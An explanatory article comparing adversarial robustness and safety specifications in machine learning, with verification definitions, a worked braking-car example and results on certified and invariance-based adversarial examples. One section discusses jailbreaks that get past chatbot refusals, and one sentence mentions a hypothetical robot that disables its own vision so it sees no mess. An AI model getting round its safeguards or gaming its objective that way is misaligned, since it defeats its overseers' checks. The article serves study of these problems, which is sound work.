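# Adversarial robustness and safety specifications in machine learning: how each is defined and how both are verified

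## What safety and security researchers mean by "robust" and "safe"

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps behaving correctly when an attacker chooses its inputs. A safety specification is a precise statement of the harmful outcomes a system must never produce, such as a collision, a lethal dose or usable instructions for a weapon. Both matter when deciding whether a trained system may be used in a car or a hospital. The two ideas come from different research traditions, and people often mean different things by "robust" and "safe".

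*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces the first published adversarial attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got messages past spam filters by deliberately changing the text. Interest rose sharply around 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture.

### A camera that reads road signs

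A driver-assistance system that recognises traffic signs through a windscreen camera uses a mathematical function, called a model, that takes an image as a list of numbers and outputs a label. An image 200 pixels wide and 200 high, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, gives a list of 120,000 numbers, and the label might be one of forty signs. If the list has n numbers and there are k possible labels, the model is f: ℝⁿ → {1, …, k}. The model is trained rather than written by hand. Its developers collect labelled photographs, and training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until it makes few mistakes on those photographs.

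An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong. In the original formulation, which Serban and colleagues reproduce, the attacker starts from a correctly classified image x and looks for the nearest image x′ that the model f classifies differently, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x). Researchers measure this distance in several ways. Counting the changed pixels suits an attack with stickers, and capping the change to any single pixel suits a faint haze over the whole picture. Researchers also use Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels each change a little.

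An attacker model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. This knowledge ranges from "white box", where the attacker has the parameters and the training data, to "black box", where the attacker can only submit images and see the labels. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. For a stop sign, "80 km/h" would be more useful to the attacker than "no parking". An image's perturbation set is all the altered versions of it that the attacker model permits. If the attacker may shift each of the image's 120,000 numbers by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, each number can take up to 17 values, and the count of possible images can have more than 147,000 digits.

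The reason for requiring the changes to be small is less obvious than the literature suggests. Serban and colleagues point out that in most deployments no person is watching the input, and that the model cannot distinguish a large perturbation from a small one. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can also cover or remove the sign, which is easier than computing a subtle pattern. Small perturbations are a good test of a model's stability, but they don't necessarily represent what an attacker would do.

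A specification is a precise statement of which outputs or behaviours are allowed for which inputs or situations. It has two halves, a precondition that picks out the cases covered and a postcondition that must hold in all of them. For the camera, one might write:

- Precondition: the image lies in the perturbation set of this photograph of a stop sign. Postcondition: the label is "stop".
- Precondition: a stop sign stands in view within 50 metres. Postcondition: the car does not accelerate past it.

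The requirement about the photograph is local robustness, which means that the decision at one given input stays the same over that input's whole perturbation set. Global robustness is more demanding, requiring that any two sufficiently similar inputs, anywhere in the domain, receive similar outputs. The requirement about the car is a safety specification because it forbids harmful outcomes. It concerns roads and vehicles instead of pixels, and it extends over time because braking changes what the camera sees next, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop. Robust safety means that the car obeys the safety specification in every situation covered and under every permitted attack, which neither requirement guarantees alone.

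### Testing and proof

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, by Goodfellow and Papernot, defines testing as running a system under various conditions and watching for defects, and verification as producing a compelling argument that the system will not misbehave over a very broad range of circumstances. It quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on ordinary software: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Testing gives a lower bound on the number of failures, while verification gives an upper bound. A tester who finds twelve altered stop signs that a car's camera misreads knows that at least twelve exist. The car's buyer wants to know the maximum number that could exist, ideally zero, and no amount of testing can establish that.

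Falsification is a deliberate search for an input that violates a specification. Finding one is conclusive because anyone can check the input, but failing to find one proves nothing by itself, since the search may have been weak. Goodfellow and Papernot give the example of a model that withstands the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that needs little computation, but fails against an attack that uses more computing time on optimisation.

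Verification in the strict sense means proving that no input in a stated set violates the specification. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, is sound if it never declares that a violated specification holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the specification holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They calculate limits on the model's scores over the whole perturbation set, and these limits are often looser than the true ones. If such a verifier shows that the score for "stop" stays above 0.5 and the score for every other sign stays below 0.4, the label cannot change and the specification holds. If it can show only that the "stop" score stays above 0.3 and the others stay below 0.4, the possible ranges overlap and it has to answer "unknown",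 even if no image in the set would change the label.

Soundness is the more dangerous property to lose, and a verifier can lose it by relying on a false assumption. Goodfellow and Papernot describe an early verifier by Huang and colleagues (2016) that scaled to large image classifiers partly by assuming that only some of the network's internal units matter for a given input. The verifier would miss an adversarial example that works through one of the ignored units. A certificate, a guarantee that a specification holds over a set of inputs or with a bounded probability of failure, is therefore of little use without a list of its assumptions.

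A proof also applies only to inputs that satisfy its precondition. Nobody can list every photograph of a stop sign that a camera will ever take, so researchers prove local robustness only around photographs they have chosen. Goodfellow and Papernot acknowledge that the neighbourhoods around these photographs are small and somewhat arbitrary. Researchers choose small neighbourhoods because people agree that every image inside one should have the same label.

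Policy documents tend to use looser vocabulary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses "verification" as the heading for assessing whether a system works as specified. It includes adversarial testing of groups of AI agents under that heading, although such testing is falsification in the stricter usage.

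### Three senses of "safe"

For engineers, safety is the ability of a system as a whole to protect people from harm. Serban and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a neural network to decide who gets a loan. The network may be easy to fool, but the bank can still operate it safely if an employee double-checks each decision. This is risk management, which means working out what an error would cause and containing it. Robustness is something like a margin, in that a car built for temperatures up to 40 degrees should still run reasonably at 41.

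Computer scientists who prove programs correct use "safety" in a sense that doesn't involve harm. In 1977, Leslie Lamport, writing about programs with several processes running at once, separated safety properties ("nothing bad ever happens") from liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formalized the distinction in 1985. They treated a run of a program as a sequence of states, possibly infinite, and a property as a set of permitted runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some finite point, after which no continuation can satisfy it. "The car never drives through a stop sign" is a safety property because a violation can't be undone by anything the car does later. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property because a car that hasn't arrived after any finite time may still do so.

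The "bad thing" here is whatever the specification forbids, even printing two letters in the wrong order. Local robustness is therefore a safety property. The run is one image going in and one label coming out, and the bad thing is a changed label. (Global robustness compares pairs of runs, so it needs an extended version of the definition.) *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, by Huang and colleagues, presents a verifier that checks whether a label stays constant near a given image. Serban and colleagues complain that robustness is "sometimes mistakenly called safety". This is a mistake under the engineers' definition of safety but not under Lamport's, so a buyer who reads "safety-verified" on a component needs to ask which definition applies.

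The third sense belongs to the field of AI safety. Its early work, from the mid-2000s, dealt with hypothetical machines far more capable than people and how to keep them beneficial. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, turned to accidents in machine-learning systems and treated security as a neighbouring field. Usage has since widened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts effects on the labour market among the systemic risks. A system could satisfy every specification written for its outputs and still put people out of work, so verifying a single model could not establish safety in this broadest sense.

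Specialists from several of these traditions did not settle on one definition of safety when they met at a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania under the US National Science Foundation. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the workshop's report, groups the participants' definitions by what safety is relative to. Safety with respect to system states means staying out of forbidden conditions. The requirement can be concrete, such as a car never exceeding the speed limit, or as general as "bad things do not happen". Safety with respect to adversaries means resilience to perturbations under an attack model. Safety with respect to people requires that a system can communicate its expected behaviour and its limits, so a model that makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons would count as unsafe.

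The grouping is useful to a verifier mainly because it shows that the three are not equally easy to prove. A speed limit is easy to write as a postcondition, but "right for the wrong reasons" is not, and the workshop lists perceived safety among the things that still lack specification languages. The participants agreed that context determines how bad an outcome is. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance.

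### Where security comes in

Security traditionally means protecting a system from people who intend to attack it. Researchers and practitioners openly disagree about how it relates to safety. Some researchers treat security problems as part of AI safety, others keep the two separate, and at least one security practitioner has argued that AI safety is part of AI security. The network-equipment company Cisco, in its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), calls both terms "inconsistently defined" and itself departs from the usual security aims of confidentiality, integrity and availability by adding accountability. The confusion is also partly linguistic, since Chinese and Russian each have a single word, *anquan* and *bezopasnost*, for both safety and security.

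Two papers have tried to distinguish safety from security carefully. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by what each protects. Safety work protects the outside world from the system, for example pedestrians from a car. Security work protects the system itself from tampering with its training data, theft of its private records, and inputs manipulated to change its decisions. The paper derives two further differences from these objectives. The fields use different threat models, since only attacks require an adversary, and they frame their problems differently in mathematical terms. The paper presents these differences as historical tendencies with plenty of overlap. A security failure often causes a safety failure, as when an attacker fools a car's camera and the car hits someone.

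*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes a sharper boundary based on intent. It defines AI safety as the avoidance of "unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, data or conditions of use, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. The paper illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. To catch accidental corruption, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver recalculates it. An attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum, so protecting against deliberate changes requires a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key the attacker does not have. For cars, a sudden downpour falls under safety and a forged GPS signal under security. Resistance to natural changes in the data likewise falls under safety, while resistance to adversarial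 examples falls under security.

The intent criterion is easy to apply to an incident report, where an investigator can ask who did what and why. It works less well for someone verifying a model. Suppose a torn poster on a stop sign happens to produce exactly the pattern that an attacker would have painted. The camera receives the same input either way, and a proof over a perturbation set containing that pattern covers both cases, so the same tool can protect against accidents and attacks. Intent also makes some cases hard to classify. A user who asks a chatbot for malicious code, and gets it, has not attacked the chatbot's data or algorithms, yet the harm is intended. Lin and colleagues list the prevention of such misuse under security, although their own definition of security, read strictly, covers only attacks on the system. Under the objectives of Qi and colleagues, preventing it is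 clearly a safety goal because the harm falls on the outside world. They admit that their binary has a grey area when users feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

The choice of label affects funding and attention. Qi and colleagues note that the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme expressly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries, while the US defence research agency DARPA funded that subject under a separate heading. Investigators from the NSF programme nonetheless counted safety with respect to adversaries as a kind of safety at the 2025 workshop. In a 2023 technical report on a language model by Touvron and colleagues, Qi and colleagues counted 299 occurrences of "safety" and five of "security", none of which referred to attacks on AI.

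Schemes differ in where they place robustness. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that plan and use tools, adopts the intent-based definitions of Lin and colleagues but discusses robustness together with safety because the two share many defences. It distinguishes distributional robustness, which concerns natural shifts such as a new climate or a new group of users, from adversarial robustness, which concerns changes crafted by an attacker. The survey describes robustness as "often necessary but not sufficient for safety". It is not sufficient because a model can reliably do the wrong thing. The model may satisfy its objective as written but not as intended, like the hypothetical cleaning robot that switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess, or its skills may carry over to new conditions when its goal does not. Robustness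 is not always necessary, because in cases like the bank's somebody else catches the errors.

### One in a million

In practice, safety and security researchers differ most clearly in how they treat rare faults. Accident analysts estimate probabilities. Suppose a car's camera misreads one sign in a million, and the car passes 100 signs a day. A single car would misread a sign about once every 27 years. A fleet of 100,000 cars would misread about ten a day, scattered over the country and many of them harmless. An engineer could weigh that figure against the number of crashes the system prevents.

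If an attacker discovers what triggers the misreading and paints it on the stop sign at a busy junction, every car with that software that passes the sign will misread it. Qi and colleagues note that a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times may occur 100% of the time when an attacker controls the conditions that trigger it. The original estimate was accurate for the distribution of road signs it described, but that distribution stopped being the relevant one when the attacker began choosing the signs.

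The mathematics reflects this. Let ℓ be a loss function, a score for how wrong an answer is, and let D be the distribution of ordinary images x with correct labels y. Reducing accidents means choosing parameters θ to minimise an average:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ].

Adversarial training, a standard defence, replaces the loss on each image by the worst loss anywhere in its perturbation set P(x):

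min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over x′ ∈ P(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) ].

This is a minimax problem, in which the defender minimises what the attacker maximises. The objective still averages over photographs, so it assumes an attacker who can alter each photograph but cannot choose which photographs are taken. It does not cover an attacker who can also pick the junction, the weather and the angle.

Safety and security researchers also weigh evidence differently. A few failures in a million trials barely change an estimate of accident risk, but in security research, a single successful attack adapted to the defence is usually enough to consider the defence broken. Qi and colleagues think it goes too far to conclude that such a defence is worthless. They cite Hendrycks and Dietterich, who found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made image classifiers substantially more resistant to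 common image corruptions, so it remained useful against accidents.

*Science of Safe AI* records a concern that overestimating the worst case makes systems overly cautious and therefore possibly less safe. A car that brakes hard for every doubtful sign, for example, will eventually endanger the driver behind it. But probabilistic guarantees rest on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in use, and they can miss rare events. The choice between the framings therefore depends on whether someone in the deployment setting has both the means and a reason to choose the inputs.

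### Jailbreaks with useless answers

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the refusal. By 2024 researchers had shown repeatedly that jailbreaks work. Critics replied that these results mattered little in practice. They usually gave the example of a jailbroken chatbot explaining how to build a bomb, and argued that such explanations tend to be too naive and impractical to put anyone in more danger than before.

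Qi and colleagues take a security perspective. They treat refusal as a property the system is supposed to have, so an attack that breaks it is a security failure regardless of how useful the resulting answer is. They defend studying the refusal mechanism in isolation because models will improve, and researchers need to learn how to protect refusals before the answers become dangerous.

Both sides can be right about a given transcript, since one is measuring harm and the other the integrity of a safeguard. They disagree about whether such models' answers will remain useless, and the critics' position on that has weakened since 2024. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, says that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The Singapore agenda adds that models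 now exceed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently circumvent the models' safeguards. Benchmark scores don't measure real attacks, and how much a jailbroken model would help a real novice is still uncertain. But the claim that the answers are harmless now needs evidence for each model.

The dispute matters for verification because "the model refuses" and "the text would not help anyone build a weapon" are different postconditions, and a test of one is weak evidence about the other. A person or another model also has to judge whether a given text breaks the written policy, and that judge can be mistaken, a problem that does not arise for a camera with forty possible labels.

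The table gives the typical usage in each community. Individual authors stray from it, and neighbouring fields borrow from one another.

| Community | "Robust" | "Safe" | Who or what causes the failure | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Works somewhat beyond the expected conditions | The whole system keeps people from harm | Faults, wear, rare conditions, human error | Risk analysis, failure rates, accident-free use |
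| Formal methods | The output stays the same across a stated set of inputs | No run ever reaches a forbidden outcome, harmful or not | Any input the precondition allows, whatever its origin | A proof, or a counterexample |
| Machine-learning research | Accuracy survives shifted or attacked inputs | Often a synonym for "robust" | Changes in the data, or an attacker | Accuracy on altered test data, sometimes a certificate |
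| AI safety | Reliable in unfamiliar conditions and under attack | No accidents or catastrophes; in wider usage, no misuse either | Badly stated goals, malfunctions, malicious users | Evaluations, adversarial testing, monitoring |
| Security | A protected property survives attackers who adapt | "Secure" is the usual word: confidentiality, integrity and availability hold | A deliberate adversary | Resistance to the best known attacks; one success refutes the claim |

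## Why a robust model can be unsafe and a safe model fragile

Local robustness compares one output of a model with another, while a safety specification compares the output with what is acceptable in the situation. A model can satisfy either without satisfying the other. Writing both in the same notation makes it easiest to see when they coincide.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Local robustness at x | for all x′ in A(x): f(x′) = f(x) |
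| Safety without attack | for all x in X: f(x) ∈ S(x) |
| Robust safety | for all x in X and all x′ in A(x): f(x′) ∈ S(x) |

Here x is the true situation, expressed as the input an accurate sensor would deliver, and X is the set of situations the specification covers. The model f takes an input and returns an output, such as a label or a command. A(x) is the perturbation set, written P(x) in the adversarial-training formula, and x′ is any input in it. The set includes x because the attacker may do nothing. S(x) is the set of outputs the safety specification permits in situation x, and ∈ means "is a member of".

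Local robustness doesn't depend on which outputs are harmful, because S doesn't appear in the first formula. The second formula doesn't include A, so safety without attack doesn't cover altered inputs. Robust safety implies safety without attack, because x belongs to A(x). It does not imply local robustness, because S(x) may contain several outputs and the attacker may be able to push the model from one to another.

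### Braking at 20 metres

Suppose a car must brake when the true distance to an obstacle is 20 metres or less, and may brake or continue at greater distances. An attacker can shift the distance reading by up to 3 metres in either direction. Then X is the range of distances from 0 to 100 metres, A(x) is every reading from x − 3 to x + 3, and S(x) is {brake} up to 20 metres and {brake, continue} beyond. The model brakes whenever the reading is t metres or less.

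With t = 22, the car is safe as long as nobody interferes, because it brakes whenever the obstacle is within 20 metres. But if the obstacle is 20 metres away and the attacker adds 3 metres to the reading, the sensor reports 23 metres and the car does not brake.

The car is robustly safe if and only if its threshold t is at least 23. The specification requires braking at every true distance x ≤ 20, and the attacker can raise the reading to at most x + 3, so the highest possible reading when the car must brake is 20 + 3 = 23. With t ≥ 23, the car brakes at all such readings, but with a lower threshold the attacker can prevent braking by showing 23 when the obstacle is at 20.

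A car with t = 25 meets this condition but is not locally robust at 24 metres. It brakes at that true distance, but an attacker who raises the reading to 26 metres makes it continue. No harm follows, because both actions are permitted at 24 metres. A car that never brakes is robust but unsafe, because no attacker can change its decision and it hits every obstacle.

| Rule | Where an attacker can flip the decision | Safe without attack | Robustly safe |
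|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes up to 22 m | Above 19 m, up to 25 m | Yes | No, fails above 19 m and up to 20 m |
| Brakes up to 25 m | Above 22 m, up to 28 m | Yes | Yes |
| Never brakes | Nowhere | No | No |
| Always brakes | Nowhere | Yes | Yes |

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) considers a classifier that, like a car that never brakes, responds the same way to every input. It always gives the same label, so it is perfectly robust to perturbations but useless. The paper concludes that a robustness figure needs to come with a measure of whether the model changes its label when it should.

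The car that always brakes passes every test in the table, which suggests that the specification is incomplete. Suppose the manufacturer adds that the car must not brake when the obstacle is more than D metres away. The attacker can now also cause harm by lowering the reading. Just beyond D metres, the reading can fall almost to D − 3, so t must be no higher than D − 3. Since t ≥ 23, D must be at least 26. If the manufacturer chooses D = 24, no threshold works, and neither does any other model that uses only the reading. A reading of 22 could come from an obstacle at 20 metres, where the car must brake, or from one at 25, where it must not. Robust safety is impossible whenever one input can arise from two situations that have no permitted output in common. The only remedies are a better sensor, a weaker attacker or a different specification.

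### When a robustness proof is also a safety proof

Most verification tools for neural networks prove something like local robustness, and in many cases such a proof can also help establish safety. If the model is locally robust at x and its decision there is correct, meaning that f(x) ∈ S(x), then it is robustly safe at x. This is because local robustness gives f(x′) = f(x) for any x′ in A(x), so f(x′) is also in S(x).

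The converse fails for the car with t = 25, which at 24 metres is robustly safe but not locally robust. It does hold where S(x) contains a single output, because the output cannot then change without becoming unsafe. This is normally the case in image classification. A photograph of a stop sign has one correct label, so robust safety there means a correct label plus local robustness. This is probably one reason machine-learning papers so often treat "robust" and "safe" as synonyms. The equivalence does not hold for commands, sentences and plans, where many outputs are acceptable.

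A second result uses the model's scores. Suppose the model computes a score g, and its output stays within S(x) as long as g(x′) ≥ 0. The score at the unaltered input, g(x) = m, is the safety margin. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the score can change:

|g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖,

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the alteration. In the worst case the whole change lowers the score, so

g(x′) ≥ m − L‖x′ − x‖,

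and the right-hand side stays at or above zero as long as ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ m/L. The margin therefore protects against every alteration of size up to m/L, provided the bound L holds over that whole distance.

For the car, the score can be t minus the reading, and the car brakes whenever the score is zero or more. One extra metre on the reading lowers the score by one, so L = 1. With the obstacle at 20 metres, t = 25 gives a margin of 5, which protects against shifts of up to 5 metres. Lowering t to 22 reduces that protection to 2 metres. Protecting against shifts of up to 3 metres requires t − 20 ≥ 3, so the lowest threshold that works is again 23.

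For the car the result is exact because the score changes at the same rate everywhere. A neural network's score changes at different rates in different places, so L has to cover the steepest change anywhere in the region. If the score changed four times as fast somewhere in that region, L would be 4 and a margin of 5 would guarantee only 1.25 metres, even if the model could withstand much more. With several labels, the margin m is the gap between the right label's score and the runner-up's. An attacker may lower one score while raising the other, so if each has Lipschitz constant L, the gap can shrink at a rate of 2L and the protected distance is m/(2L), which is easily mistaken for m/L.

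### Four definitions that give different answers

The Lipschitz condition is one of four definitions of robustness that *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) extracts from common training methods and compares. In these definitions, f returns a list of scores, one for each label, and x is an image from the dataset.

| Definition | What must hold for every x′ within distance ε of x | Point of comparison |
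|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The true label has the highest score | The true label |
| Strong classification robustness | The true label's score exceeds a fixed number η | The true label |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ | The network's own output at x |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ | The network's own output at x |

Classification robustness is a special case of robust safety in which S(x) contains only the true label, so a network that consistently gives the wrong answer fails it. Casadio and colleagues consider this a defect because it mixes accuracy with robustness, and they recommend comparing against the network's own output where possible. This is reasonable when training a network, where one may want to adjust accuracy and robustness separately. But someone approving a braking system needs either the true label in the formula or separate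 evidence that the network's decision on the unaltered input was right.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, since moving the input by at most ε moves the output by at most εL. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5, because no other label can then score higher. But neither definition based on the true label implies or follows from either definition based on the network's output. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with an unclear handwritten digit to which a network gives a 51% chance of being a 7. If a tiny perturbation raises this to 91%, the label stays the same, so classification robustness holds despite the suspicious jump in confidence. If the perturbation lowers it to 49%, the label flips to 9, so classification robustness fails even though the scores have hardly moved.

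The difference is large in practice. The same study trained small networks, with 30 units in the hidden layer, to recognise ten kinds of German traffic sign. It then used a verifier called Marabou to check three of the definitions, all but strong classification robustness, around each of 200 test images. The network trained for Lipschitz robustness met the standard definition at 97% of the images, classification robustness at 4.5%, and Lipschitz robustness at none. Much of the gap comes from the tolerance. The scores ran from −100 to 100, and the standard definition let them move by 10, which is enough to reverse the order of two labels with close scores. On pictures of clothing, the corresponding figures were 100%, 34% and none. A supplier could therefore truthfully report either 97% or 4.5% "verified robustness" for the same traffic-sign network, but only the lower figure concerns whether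 the network still classifies a stop sign as a stop sign.

### The gaps between test points

All four definitions apply to one input at a time, and a proof at one input guarantees nothing at another. Suppose an inspector checks the car with t = 22 at true distances of 5, 15, 30 and 40 metres. The decision is correct at each distance, and no shift of 3 metres changes it. The inspector can therefore issue four valid certificates, even though the car fails at 20 metres.

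When the input is a single number, the inspector can close the gaps. Checks centred on readings of 3, 9, 15 and 20 metres, each extending 3 metres either way, cover every reading from 0 to 23, and the car fails the last of them. The road-sign camera's images contain 120,000 numbers each, and if each check covers a shift of 8 steps either way, the number of checks needed to cover every possible image has more than 141,000 digits. Most possible images are noise that no camera would record, so the region that matters is far smaller. But nobody knows its shape, and Casadio and colleagues note that researchers approximate it by the union of the small regions around their training images. A result such as "certified at 87% of test images" is therefore a statistic about a sample, which supports an estimate for similar images but leaves the rest of the domain unproved.

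Global robustness looks like the natural repair, since it covers the whole domain at once:

for all x and x′ in X with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: f(x) = f(x′).

Global robustness is a different kind of property from local robustness. Once the model's label for a chosen photograph is known, one further run can violate local robustness by giving a nearby image a different label. No single run can violate global robustness, as *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) points out. A violation takes two runs, such as one that labels an image "stop" and another that labels an almost identical image "80 km/h". Computer scientists call a property that relates several runs a hyperproperty, and one that two runs are enough to violate a 2-safety property. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) verify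 such properties by combining two copies of the network into a single network with two inputs and two outputs. A violation then shows up in one run of the combined network, so existing verifiers can search for it, although the network they search is twice the size.

Taken literally, though, global robustness is too strong. The car that brakes up to 25 metres violates it, because readings of 25 and 25.1 lead to different actions. If the domain is continuous, any model that gives different answers at two points also violates it, because the label must change somewhere along a series of steps shorter than ε from one point to the other. Only constant models satisfy it, and for the car those are the two that always or never brake.

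Athavale and colleagues relax the requirement by using confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its top label. If the confidence for at least one of two nearby inputs exceeds a threshold κ, both must receive the same label. The network may therefore change its label near a boundary as long as its confidence there does not exceed κ. They tested this on small networks trained on four public datasets of personal records. For a network that predicts credit risk, the verifier found violations at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75. The other three networks were robust at every threshold above 0.5, with proofs that took 50 seconds or less.

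However, a confident mistake can satisfy the property as well as a confident correct answer, and the credit network was right 71% of the time. One of the other three networks was trained on data from COMPAS, a tool that judges and parole officers use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. This network had been proved robust, but the verifier still found pairs of people who differed in ethnicity, were otherwise alike within the set tolerances, and received different predictions, even at a confidence threshold of 0.99. It could rule out such pairs only at a threshold of 0.999, and that proof took almost three hours. If the specification counts discriminatory treatment of defendants as a harm, this network provably violates it despite being provably robust.

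### Attacks that change the situation

In the formula for robust safety the permitted outputs are S(x), because the attacker has falsified a reading while the obstacle stayed where it was. An attacker can also move the obstacle. Suppose someone pushes a shopping trolley towards the car, so that the true distance falls from 22 metres to 19 and the sensor correctly reports 19. The car now has to act on the new situation, and the requirement becomes:

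for all x in X and all x′ in A(x): f(x′) ∈ S(x′).

A car that brakes at readings up to 20 metres meets this requirement without any extra allowance, since it does the right thing in every situation the attacker can create. Local robustness would be the wrong goal for this car, because it drives on at 22 metres and a locally robust model would then have to keep driving at 19, where it should brake. If the attacker can both move the trolley and falsify the reading, the threshold goes back up to 23.

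It is less obvious which formula applies to images, because the picture is both the reading and, often, the only record of what was there. The usual definition of local robustness avoids the question by assuming that no permitted change alters the right answer. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this a "subtle underlying assumption" of the field and makes the same assumption about natural changes such as snow, which may cover a scene as long as the label stays correct. If the assumption is false, a model can be robust to changes that should alter its answer.

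### Certified models that miss a real change

Between 2018 and 2020, a group of researchers showed that an image can be altered so that the right answer changes but the model's answer does not. They called such images invariance-based adversarial examples. In an ordinary adversarial example, the model's answer changes even though the right answer stays the same.

The idea comes from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an image classifier that can also run backwards, from its internal numbers to an image. Only some of those numbers determine the label. They took these from one photograph and the rest from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, yet the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 labels as the first. A gradient-based version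 of the attack had a similar effect on a standard network. The experiment showed that a classifier can miss changes to what an image depicts, but it didn't contradict any robustness proof, because the changes had no size limit and the networks had no robustness certificate.

The 2019 follow-up paper added a size limit and gave the example of a digit classifier that turns every grey pixel fully black or white before classifying the image. This removes most small changes in brightness, which makes the classifier very robust. But it can also remove a faint grey stroke that turns a 1 into a 4 for a human reader.

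Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then tested a model that did have a certificate. They used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues had proved in 2019 that their model kept the correct label for at least 87% of the test images, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4. Tramèr's team used a program to alter 100 test images within this limit, moving each digit towards a similar-looking image of another digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered images, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program succeeded with 37% of its images and the researcher with 88%.

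On the program's 100 images, the certified model returned the original label 96% of the time and matched the human labels 63% of the time. It matched the human labels on only 12% of the hand-made images. The proof correctly established that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in A(x), but A(x) included images for which the original label was no longer right.

Training for robustness seems to have made this worse. With a limit of 0.3, the program altered 21 images enough to change the label people gave them. An undefended network gave the new label to a third of these images, and an adversarially trained network gave it to none. Twenty-one images are a small sample, but agreement with people also fell as robustness rose in a series of networks trained against increasingly large perturbations.

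It is less clear how far this carries over to other systems. A limit of 0.4 is more than ten times the usual limit for small colour photographs, about 0.03, at which people rarely notice any change. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, and they expected the same trade-off elsewhere once models improved. Whether the failure is a safety failure also depends on how the model is used. A handwritten digit has no correct reading apart from what people see in it, so S(x′) is the right standard. If an attacker alters a car's video feed so that a stop sign looks like a speed limit sign, the sign at the junction is still a stop sign, so S(x) is the right standard and the model that still answers "stop" is the safe one.

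A measure of distance that matches human judgement would keep A(x) from ever reaching an image with a different right answer, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that, in general, constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With such a measure, every image would lie closer to the images of its own class than to any other, so copying the label of the nearest known example would always give the right answer and the model would be unnecessary.

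*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on MNIST with 100 ordinary adversarial images and the 100 hand-made images that Tramèr's team had published. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the ordinary attacks from 0% to 88.9% but lowered it on the hand-made images from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of attack at once, with new labels from ten volunteers for 500 images, gave 79.0% on the ordinary attacks and 71.0% on the hand-made images. Training on one kind after the other worked less well. Training on both at once is a modest compromise, and it depends on people labelling the altered images.

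*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examines small colour photographs, where the conflict appears when the limit doubles from 8/255 to 16/255. At the larger limit, an altered frog can look partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training still trains the model to answer "frog". For one standard method, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 81% to 65% when training used the larger limit. Addepalli and colleagues divide the perturbation set by what a person would see. The model should keep its answer where the person's label stays the same and change it to match where the label changes. They set no requirement where a person could give no label. They reported better robustness than earlier methods at both limits. However, collecting human labels during training is too expensive, so they used automatic substitutes, and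 they tested only whether the model keeps its answer when it should, not whether it changes its answer when it should.

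## Writing down the safety requirement and the attacker's powers

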